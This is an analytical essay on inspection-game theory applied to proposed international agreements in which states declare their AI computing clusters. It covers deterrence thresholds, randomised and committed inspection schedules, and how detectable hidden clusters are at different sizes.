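# Inspection games and the incentive to hide AI training clusters under compute declaration agreements

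## What a compute declaration regime asks of states, and how one could cheat

Under a compute declaration agreement, states report their large AI computing facilities to one another or to a common body, and accept checks on what they report. "Compute" is shorthand for computing power, and the facilities are clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips wired together that can train a new AI model. Supporters of such agreements argue that rivals have little reason to believe a government's promise to limit its AI development unless they can check it, and that the more valuable everyone thinks advanced AI is, the less a bare promise reassures anyone.

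No compute declaration agreement is in force. Evidence on how one would work comes from draft texts, estimates of what outsiders can detect, and arms control, where treaties on nuclear weapons, missiles and biological weapons have raised the same question for decades. Arms control also produced much of the mathematics of inspection games, which model a contest between a party that may secretly break a rule and a party with limited means of catching it. Here the rule is a declaration regime, under which states agree to report their AI computing facilities above a set size and accept checks on the reports. The secret breach is a hidden cluster, an undeclared group of AI chips large enough to fall under the agreement. The question is when a state would think a hidden cluster worth building.

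### Why chips are the thing to declare

Governments worried about dangerous AI would presumably prefer to limit what a system can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting computation instead, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training also requires algorithms and data, but people can carry algorithms in their heads, and data is easy to copy. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects with serial numbers, the good ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and somebody has to house, power and cool them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a UN advisory board, lists computing power among the most promising places to verify what AI developers do. Its first reason is that advanced models cannot do without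 it.

Few firms can make AI chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. They add that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory the chips use, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the whole process depends on. China's emerging supply chain makes production somewhat less concentrated. Still, a new chip usually comes from one of a handful of known plants and leaves sales records. Sites with thousands of chips are detectable by their size and electricity use, and the biggest are the easiest to find.

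Chips differ widely in speed, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set this at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip that does twice as many counts as two. The unit leaves out memory, which also matters in training. They think memory matters less than speed, but their definition of a cluster also includes a memory limit.

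As algorithms improve, the same number of chips can do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to keep out the same models. They therefore also want to restrict research. Chip limits alone would not slow research enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points to early work suggesting that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations on less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

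### Two drafts of a regime

The text by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team is the closest thing to a treaty on the subject. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until this can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the checks.

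States would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory, if the chips share a location, have fast links between them, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed this threshold by accident. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming they had broken.

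The same draft also limits how much computation a training run may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would face no requirements. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic half of their capacity reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so a group of chips too small to declare is also too slow to train a forbidden model in reasonable time. The draft provides for sanctions against violators and, if those fail, action to disrupt their AI development.

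*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a different bargain. It is a detailed story of how the two governments could act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Computing power keeps growing in this story. According to a summary titled *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, AI scales up rapidly under joint supervision in the early 2030s, then pauses in the mid-2030s, when models are on the level of a human genius, to give safety research time to catch up.

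Under Plan A, the two governments would order chipmakers to ship only to licensed customers and would send auditors from both countries to check compliance. For chips already sold, auditors would start with the giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog essay on the scenario, reports the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would then work in audited facilities that the plan calls "whitesites". Rodriguez and Cox explain in a podcast episode summary that each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the result. They put the cost of the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the price of each new data centre. The hardware does not exist yet, and the plan allows one to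 two years to develop it.

Both plans acknowledge that some chips will escape the count. Under Plan A, 1.5% would. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, that would be 15,000, more than 900 times the size at which the MIRI draft begins to require declaration. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A member of their team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape worldwide, but adds that nobody knows. Plan A's answer is that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the growing open projects. That is reasonable while the open projects are growing, but it looks weaker during the pause, when they stand still and a hidden project could continue.

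### What states have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no state has a publicly known duty to declare its AI computing power to another. The two governments that matter most have only a dialogue and a planned hotline so far.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their Washington summit in late September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled further talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. When the White House announced the arrangement, which it calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, it did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε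 κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before setting up a hotline, both governments would need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. A declaration regime would need similar rules sooner, since a government cannot declare clusters it does not know its firms have.

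The November summit in Shenzhen added little. Shortly before it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China days earlier.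 Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Press coverage up to 21 November leaves it unclear whether the dialogue's own November round took place.

Verification remains something that outsiders recommend. IFP, an American think tank, urges Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, attacks Plan A as politically unrealistic but grants that large data centres, chip plants and power supplies are easier to observe than ordinary software work. The forms of cooperation he considers include mutual notifications and managed access to declared civilian clusters.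 These would amount to a modest declaration regime, covering only what each side chose to show.

### Misusing a declared site and hiding another

If the two governments signed an agreement, a state could still cheat by hiding a forbidden training run among the permitted work at a facility it had declared. The inspecting state would at least know where to look. It could demand the training code, post inspectors in the building or, in the extreme case, have the chips switched off and check that they draw no power. How well the subtler methods would work is an open research question.

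The other way to cheat is to keep a site off the register. A state might stockpile chips before the agreement takes effect, divert them from a production line, or smuggle them in. It might keep many groups of 16 chips, each legal by itself, and secretly link them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft explicitly forbids this, along with rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A state might also buy gaming processors in bulk and modify them for AI work, though MIRI considers that method very easy to detect.

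Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. It is correct if everything the state listed exists and is as described, and complete if the state left nothing out.

Checking that a declaration is correct is mostly a matter of sampling enough chips. If a state declares a building with 50,000 chips but secretly moves 5% of them elsewhere and leaves dummies in the racks, inspectors who examine 60 chips picked at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. They can examine more chips to improve those odds. This works because the register gives inspectors a list to sample from. No such list exists for undeclared sites, so inspectors who search 60 warehouses and find nothing learn very little about the rest of the country.

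Chip accounting can show how many chips are unaccounted for, but not why. If factory and customs records show that a state has obtained a million H100-equivalents, and its register lists 985,000, then 15,000 are missing. The gap could come from unrecorded breakage, bad bookkeeping, a sale abroad or a hidden cluster. To find out which, the inspecting state has to use satellite images, informants, power data and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues write that being confident nobody is running a secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge for their own draft. They also expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding some chips.

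### Choices that depend on the other side

Whether a state hides a cluster depends on how hard it expects the other side to look, and how hard the other side looks depends on how likely it thinks the state is to hide one. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way, and a tram line without ticket gates can illustrate its terms.

The players are the parties whose choices affect the outcome, here a passenger and a tram company that cannot afford an inspector on every tram. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, a passenger who rides without paying is 3 euros better off than an honest one if no inspector comes, and much worse off if caught. When the outcome depends on chance, players weight each payoff by its probability.

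A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If an inspector is certain to board, the passenger's best response is to buy a ticket, and if no inspector will board, it is to ride without one. If every passenger buys a ticket, the company's best response is to send out no inspectors, and if nobody does, it is to send out all of them. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing their choice alone.

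In the tram example, no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. If the company always inspects, everyone pays and the inspectors catch no one. If it therefore stops inspecting, people stop paying. A stable outcome can exist if both sides randomise, deciding how often to do something but leaving each occasion to chance. The company checks some trams, picked at random, and some passengers sometimes ride without paying. Passengers may know roughly how often inspectors ride, but not whether one will board at the next stop.

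Under a declaration regime, the inspected state is like the passenger and the inspecting state is like the tram company. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles. The analogy makes inspection look easier than it is, because a tram inspector who reaches a passenger can see whether there is a ticket, and the police will back up the fine. It also treats a government as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs, which no government is. But the passenger's reasoning still applies. How often the company must inspect depends on the size of the fare relative to the fine, and a state tempted to hide a cluster would similarly weigh a secret lead against the consequences of being caught.

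## The inspection game and the detection probability that deters cheating

The simplest inspection game has two players with two choices each, like the passenger and the tram company. The inspected state either complies with the declaration regime or hides a cluster, and the inspecting state either searches for hidden clusters or does not. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. A search here means anything the inspecting state does in a given period to look for undeclared sites, from studying satellite images to demanding a challenge inspection. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) gives the inspector two aims, to deter violations and to detect any that occur as surely and as soon as possible. The first aim can require much less searching than the second.

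### What each outcome is worth

Solving the game requires a number for each outcome. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out these numbers for two rival countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Cheating in Gan's model means continuing that development in secret, and a hidden cluster would be the obvious way to do it.

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, but if only one advances, it takes full control. The assumed probability of an AI catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

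If both countries comply, each has a 90% chance of surviving with half of the control, which is worth 3, minus 0.2, for a payoff of 2.5. A country that cheats unnoticed has an 80% chance of 5, minus 0.8, for a payoff of 3.2. If its rival notices in time, the rival resumes its own programme and both are back in a race, where each has a 60% chance of 3, minus 0.8, for a payoff of 1.0. A country that keeps waiting while its rival pulls ahead gets 0.6.

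Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the other numbers are illustrative too. The numbers are still useful because a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the result changes.

In Gan's game, both countries pay for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat. In the textbook game, the inspecting state decides whether a search is worth the money, so the game must include the cost of a search. Suppose a search costs 0.08, a figure chosen only to give round results, and always finds any hidden cluster. The inspected state's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

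| | Inspecting state searches | Inspecting state does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state complies | 2.5 / 2.42 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Inspected state hides a cluster | 1.0 / 0.92 | 3.2 / 0.6 |

### The deterrence threshold

The inspected state gets 2.5 from complying, whether or not anyone searches. If it hides a cluster, it gets 3.2 if the other side fails to find the cluster in time and 1.0 if the other side finds it in time. If p is the detection probability, meaning the chance that the inspecting state finds a hidden cluster in time for the finding to matter, then hiding yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That equals 2.5 when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so a state does better on average by complying only if the detection probability is higher than that.

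The general formula needs only two quantities. The gain from undetected cheating, G, is how much better off a state is if it cheats unnoticed than if it complies, here 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. The loss on exposure, L, is how much worse off it is if the other side finds it out, here 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Cheating pays on average as long as (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. The deterrence threshold, p*, is the lowest detection probability at which it no longer pays:

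p* = G / (G + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, so multiplying every payoff by a hundred doesn't change it. The threshold is 50% if the loss from exposure (L) equals the gain from success (G), and 9% if the loss is ten times the gain.

Gan's loss of 1.5 comes entirely from the rival's return to the race, which makes catastrophe more likely and development more expensive. Adding sanctions or any other real penalty would push the threshold below 32%. The threshold rises with the value a government places on winning. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, G and L would both be 2.1 and the threshold would be 50%. At even higher values, it would climb towards 70%, given Gan's catastrophe risks. If control were worth only 2, complying and cheating unnoticed would have the same payoff, so a government would have no incentive to cheat.

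Even when inspectors meet the threshold, an attempt can still be likely to succeed. At a 32% detection probability, as Gan notes, a state that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. That probability is enough if inspectors aim to deter a calculating government. They need a much higher one if they mainly worry about a government that misjudges the odds or wants control more than its rival supposes.

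The calculation also assumes that the inspected state expects its rival to comply. A state that believes its rival is already cheating gets 1.0 by racing but 0.6 by waiting if it fails to find the rival's cluster in time, so it has no reason to stay honest. Gan therefore finds that a race on both sides remains an equilibrium even with enough monitoring to deter cheating. A few thousand hidden chips fall far short of a decisive secret advance, but the mutual suspicion that Scher and colleagues foresee would weaken the expectation of compliance on which the 32% depends.

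A search can miss an existing cluster, so the detection probability is the chance that the inspecting state searches multiplied by the chance that a search succeeds. If searches succeed half the time, the inspecting state has to search in 64% of periods to reach a detection probability of 32%. If they succeed 35% of the time, it has to search in 91% of periods. If they succeed only 25% of the time, no search frequency deters the inspected state, because even under constant searching it averages 2.65 from hiding, against 2.5 from complying.

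### Why neither side settles on a fixed choice

If a search always finds a hidden cluster, no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium, as in the tram example, so both sides randomize in equilibrium.

A player is willing to randomise only when both of its choices have the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the other side indifferent. By the calculation above, the inspected state is indifferent between hiding and complying when the chance of a search is 32%, so the inspecting state must search 32% of the time.

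The same reasoning gives the probability h that the inspected state hides a cluster. Searching lowers the inspecting state's payoff by 0.08, but raises it by 0.4 if there is a cluster to find, because the state can then rejoin the race at 1.0 instead of waiting at 0.6. Searching and not searching give the same expected payoff when 0.4 × h = 0.08, so h is 20%. In equilibrium, the inspecting state searches 32% of the time, the inspected state hides a cluster 20% of the time, and about 14% of the time there is a cluster that nobody finds. The inspected state's average payoff is 2.5, the same as if it had complied, and the inspecting state's is 2.12.

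The model can apply even if no government decides at random whether to cheat, because the inspecting state's decision depends on its own uncertainty. If it cannot tell which kind of government it faces, and thinks that about one in five would cheat in these circumstances, it is in the same position as if a single government cheated at random with that probability.

Cheating is more common when searches can miss it. If a search succeeds only half the time, it is worth half as much, so the inspecting state searches only if it thinks cheating is twice as likely. The equilibrium rate of cheating rises to 40%. If a search succeeds only a quarter of the time, the inspected state always cheats, even though the inspecting state always searches. Searching is still worthwhile because a 25% chance of gaining 0.4 is worth 0.1, which is more than the search's cost of 0.08. If a search costs more than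 it could gain, the inspecting state never searches and the inspected state always cheats.

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, analysed a similar game with its own costs and benefits, in which an inspection can miss a violation. When the two sides choose at the same time, the game has three possible equilibria, and the inspected party is not certain to comply in any of them.

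### Heavier penalties and the rate of cheating

The 20% chance that the inspected state hides a cluster depends only on the inspecting state's payoffs. It is the cost of a search divided by the value of a successful one. If other governments threaten sanctions that raise the inspected state's loss on exposure from 1.5 to 2.8, the deterrence threshold falls to 0.7/3.5, or 20%, and the inspecting state searches in only 20% of periods. The inspected state still hides a cluster 20% of the time, and because searches are less frequent, the chance of an undiscovered cluster rises from 14% to 16%.

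Tsebelis's *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) made this result famous among political scientists with a game between the police and drivers who might speed. When the fine goes up, drivers at first slow down. The police find fewer offenders, so they patrol less. Drivers notice and speed up again, until the old rate of speeding returns with fewer patrols. The police patrol rate in this game is G/(G + L), the same as the threshold above.

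Tsebelis criticised analysts who treat an opponent like the weather. Someone without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver cannot do the same with the chance of being caught, because the police respond to what drivers do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island until he found a footprint, and argued that it was common in work on crime, regulation and international sanctions. He argued that making honesty more rewarding, like increasing punishment, reduces patrols and leaves the offence rate unchanged. By this logic, a treaty that offered compliant states access to foreign chips would lead to less inspection and the same amount of cheating. He concluded that reducing cheating requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

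Halving the cost of a search to 0.04 halves the equilibrium rate of cheating, from 20% to 10%. Raising the value of a discovery to the inspecting state also reduces cheating. Sanctions can backfire if they hurt the state that imposes them. If punishing a cheat costs the inspecting state 0.1, a discovery is worth only 0.3 to it, so it has less reason to search, and cheating rises from 20% to about 27%.

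Tsebelis offered only thin, indirect evidence for the paradox that penalties have no effect on crime. He relied mainly on a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin found that research had not rigorously confirmed any deterrent effect of penalties. That finding is consistent with Tsebelis's model, but also with the possibility that penalties deter crime and the data are too poor to show it. Some of the studies found more crime where penalties were heavier, but as Tsebelis himself suggested, that may be because legal systems get stricter when crime increases.

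He did show that the result still holds if each side is slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs, or if the public is made up of short-sighted individuals who choose whatever gives them the higher payoff. It also largely holds if offenders can choose among many crimes and the police among many kinds of patrol. This matters here because a state can cheat in several ways, such as linking small legal clusters or diverting chips from a factory.

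This result depends on the inspector being able to deter cheating by inspecting often enough. Tsebelis's police can always do that, but a state looking for hidden clusters may not be able to. If its search succeeds only 25% of the time and the loss on exposure is 1.5, the inspected state always cheats. Raising the loss to 2.8 lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence to 20%, which the search can reach. Both sides then randomise again, and the inspected state cheats 80% of the time. The improvement is modest, but a heavier penalty can make deterrence possible when detection would otherwise be too weak.

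*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) is a debate about Tsebelis's original article, published a year earlier. William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated. Peter Ordeshook argued that a two-player model was not enough and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defended his analysis.

Bianco's point has some relevance to a declaration regime. Two governments that meet year after year can reward each other's restraint and stop doing so after an offence. A state that searched less this year would have to consider how its rival might respond next year, so it might keep searching even when it would have no reason to in a single round. But this incentive depends on the game being repeated. If a hidden cluster could produce a breakout, meaning a secret advance that gives one side a decisive lead before the other can respond, the game that matters most might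 be played only once.

Ordeshook's objection applies too. The head of an inspection agency may want discoveries for reasons of career or pride, whatever their value to the state. Such an agency would keep looking even after sanctions became heavier. The inspecting side's payoffs would then differ from those in the table, and the odd result would weaken.

### Announcing the search policy in advance

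In the games so far, the inspecting state decides in each period whether a search is worthwhile. It could instead commit in advance to searching at random with a fixed probability. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspector can announce this probability openly, but the other party has promised to comply and can hardly announce a probability of cheating. The inspector therefore moves first, and the other side can only react.

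Suppose the inspecting state commits to searching in a randomly chosen 33% of periods, and a search always finds a hidden cluster. The inspected state then expects 3.2 − 2.2 × 0.33, or about 2.47, from hiding a cluster and 2.5 from complying, so it always complies. When both sides randomised, the inspecting state searched about as often, but the inspected state cheated 20% of the time. After paying for its searches, the inspecting state now gets about 2.47, up from 2.12, and the inspected state still gets 2.5.

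Kilgour and Brams reached the same conclusion for their game. If an inspection's chance of detecting a violation is above a threshold, an inspector that announces its strategy and credibly commits to it can deter violation with certainty, and both sides generally do at least as well as they would without the commitment. With Gan's payoffs that threshold is the same 32%, so committing to a search that succeeds 25% of the time would still not deter cheating.

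*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, calls this arrangement leadership and treats it as a natural fit for inspection. Part of the reason is that commitment changes what the inspecting state gains from searching. A state that decides case by case gains only a chance to catch a cheat, which is worth 0.4 to it, so it will never spend more than 0.4 on a search. If the state commits itself, it gains compliance, which is worth 1.5 compared with a race at 1.0. Since it then has to search only about a third of the time, it could spend more than ten times as much on each search.

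Higher penalties also have the effect common sense suggests when the inspector announces its inspection rate first. Raising the loss on exposure from 1.5 to 2.8 lowers the rate it has to announce from 32% to 20%. Cheating stays at zero, so the inspector can inspect less without any increase in cheating. The paradox in Tsebelis's article then becomes an ordinary trade-off between penalties and inspections.

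Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium also describes games where one side moves after the other, which seems to contradict this. He reasoned that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, the public stops offending altogether, and the police then want to patrol less. This assumes that the police can still change their patrol rate, whereas Kilgour and Brams assume that the inspector has committed to its inspection rate. The order of moves matters only when the inspector is committed in this way.

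Governments may struggle to commit to an announced inspection policy, because when the policy works, the searches find nothing. Each search costs 0.08 and, taken alone, is a waste of money. After ten years without a finding, somebody will propose halving the budget, and if the rival hears about it, the policy will no longer deter cheating. A treaty could help by fixing the number of searches, funding an inspectorate for many years at a time, or letting a public lottery pick the dates. The joint body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose decisions either Washington or Beijing could veto, would be poorly suited to securing this commitment if the veto extended to individual searches.

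The inspector announces only how often it will search. If the inspected state also knew the dates and places, it could avoid them.

An inspecting state may have to announce a search rate without knowing its rival's payoffs. Suppose it cannot tell whether the rival values control at 4 or at 8. A promise to search 33% of the time deters a rival that values control at 4 but not one that values it at 8, whose threshold is 50%. If searches are cheap and reliable, the inspecting state should announce a rate slightly above 50%, which raises its cost by less than 0.02. If a search succeeds 40% of the time, no announced rate will deter the rival that values control at 8.

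### A few inspections over many periods

In theory, the inspector can announce a percentage, but governments that have to let foreign inspectors in would rather agree on a fixed number, such as a number of visits a year, because it limits the intrusion. Dresher (1962) studied this case in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events within a fixed period, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. Dresher also allowed for a violator who tampers with the population from which the inspector draws its sample, which is also a concern when the inspected state writes its own register.

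Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. There are n periods, and the inspector may inspect in k of them. The smuggler may attempt at most one illegal act, in any period. The smuggler knows k and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection catches any illegal act in the same period but none from other periods.

Gan's payoffs fit directly into this game. With two periods and one inspection, let x be the chance that the inspecting state uses its inspection in the first period. If the inspected state cheats at once, its average payoff is 3.2 − 2.2x. If it waits, it can see whether the inspection comes in the first period. If it does, no inspection remains to deter the state, so it cheats in the second period and gets 3.2. If it does not, the inspection is certain to come in the second period, so the state complies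 and gets 2.5. The average payoff from waiting is therefore 2.5 + 0.7x.

To keep the better of these two options as low as possible, the inspecting state makes their payoffs equal. That gives 2.9x = 0.7, so x is about 24%. The inspected state can then expect about 2.67 from either option. This is more than the 2.5 it would get by complying, so one inspection in two periods does not deter cheating.

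The game with three periods and one inspection can be solved the same way, working backwards from the two-period result. Let y be the probability of an inspection in the first period. If the inspected state cheats at once, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2y. If it waits, it can expect 3.2 if the inspection has been used, or 2.67, the value of the two-period game, if it has not. Cheating at once and waiting give the same expected payoff, 2.77, when y is about 19%.

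Ferguson and Melolidakis give Maschler's closed formula for any number of periods and inspections. For a three-period agreement, it yields the following.

| Inspections in three periods | Average payoff of a well-timed plan to cheat | Payoff of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.5 |

Two inspections in three periods come close to deterring cheating, but only an inspection in every period removes the temptation. Spreading the same share of inspections over more periods helps somewhat, as four inspections in twelve periods leave a cheat with about 2.66, compared with 2.77 for one in three.

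The inspected state can count visits, so once it has seen the last one permitted, it can cheat safely until the agreement comes up for renewal. The inspecting state therefore tends to hold its visit back. In the three-period game, it inspects in the first period 19% of the time, in the second 19%, and in the last 61%. Announcing this plan in advance does not solve the problem. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) found that when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. In the three-period example, the inspector uses its visit before the last period 39% of the time, and the state then cheats.

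Two changes would solve this problem, but each gives up something governments like about quotas. One is to drop the fixed number and draw lots in every period. A 32% chance of inspection in each of three periods means fewer than one inspection on average, yet it deters cheating throughout because past draws don't help predict the next one. The burden would be less predictable, however, with about a 24% chance of two or three inspections. The other change is to hide the inspections. If the inspected state could not see whether the single search had already happened, the inspecting state could place it in any of the three periods with equal probability. A violation in any one period would then face a 33% chance of inspection, just above the threshold for deterrence. This can work with satellites and informants, but not with a visiting team of foreign inspectors, whom the inspected state would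 see.

Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version of the game in which the violator can cheat in every period and is penalized each time it is caught, but can carry on. The inspector's best plan is to inspect with the same probability in every period until its inspections run out, regardless of how many remain. With Gan's payoffs, that probability is again 32%. This version suits small offences, such as a late or careless register, better than a secret attempt to take the lead. For arms control, Ferguson and Melolidakis prefer an earlier version by von Stengel, in which the game ends the first time the inspector catches the violator. In that version, the inspector's best plan does not depend on how many violations the other side intends, so the inspector need not guess that number.

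Von Stengel's 2016 paper allows the reward for a violation to vary between periods, as in a series of thefts of nuclear material where the last theft may be worth more than all the others. A secret training run is similar, since half a run gives a state little that it can use. A hidden cluster also differs from Dresher's seismic events because it stays in place throughout the run. An inspection in the wrong month misses a nuclear test, which is over in a moment, but a search at any point during a training run could find the cluster, which has to draw power and employ people the whole time.

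The inspecting state gains a good deal when a cluster must stay hidden for several periods. Over three periods, a 12% chance of discovery in each gives the 32% overall chance needed to deter. A search with a 25% chance of success, too low to deter in the single-period game, gives a 44% chance when done twice. Both calculations assume that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. They are wrong if whatever defeated the first search also defeats the second, as it might if the cluster sits in a basement under a steelworks that hides its power use. In the worst case, every search gives the same result, and ten searches have the same 25% chance of finding the cluster as one.

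## How likely a hidden cluster is to be found

An inspecting state needs a 32% chance of detecting a hidden cluster to deter a state with Gan's payoffs. The chance it could achieve in practice depends on the cluster's size, how long the cluster has to stay hidden and how much effort goes into looking for it. Published research covers size much better than time or effort.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what cluster size each part of a chip agreement stops working. They divide enforcement into preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, preventing the diversion of new ones, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the cluster size that matters shrinks, because the other two tasks deal with chips that are already known.

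They think a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. Detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out that a state concealing its sites could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. These judgements are verbal, so converting them into a detection probability takes guesswork.

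### What outsiders can see at each size

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual from above. The smaller the cluster, the less cooling it needs and the more ordinary its equipment looks.

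| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Detectability without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinguishing feature |

The evidence for drawing the line at 10 MW is thin. It comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

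A perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a program recognises 20 large sites out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The owners of these data centres were also not hiding them from a rival government. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single piece of open research, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure could therefore be wrong in either direction.

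Proposed AI agreements would cover much smaller clusters. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit on computing speed above which chips need monitoring or a licence. The limits are equivalent to 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100s. A state that agreed to any of these limits would be promising to declare clusters that satellites are unlikely to find.

Electricity records have a similar weakness at small sizes. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of around 0.1 MW.

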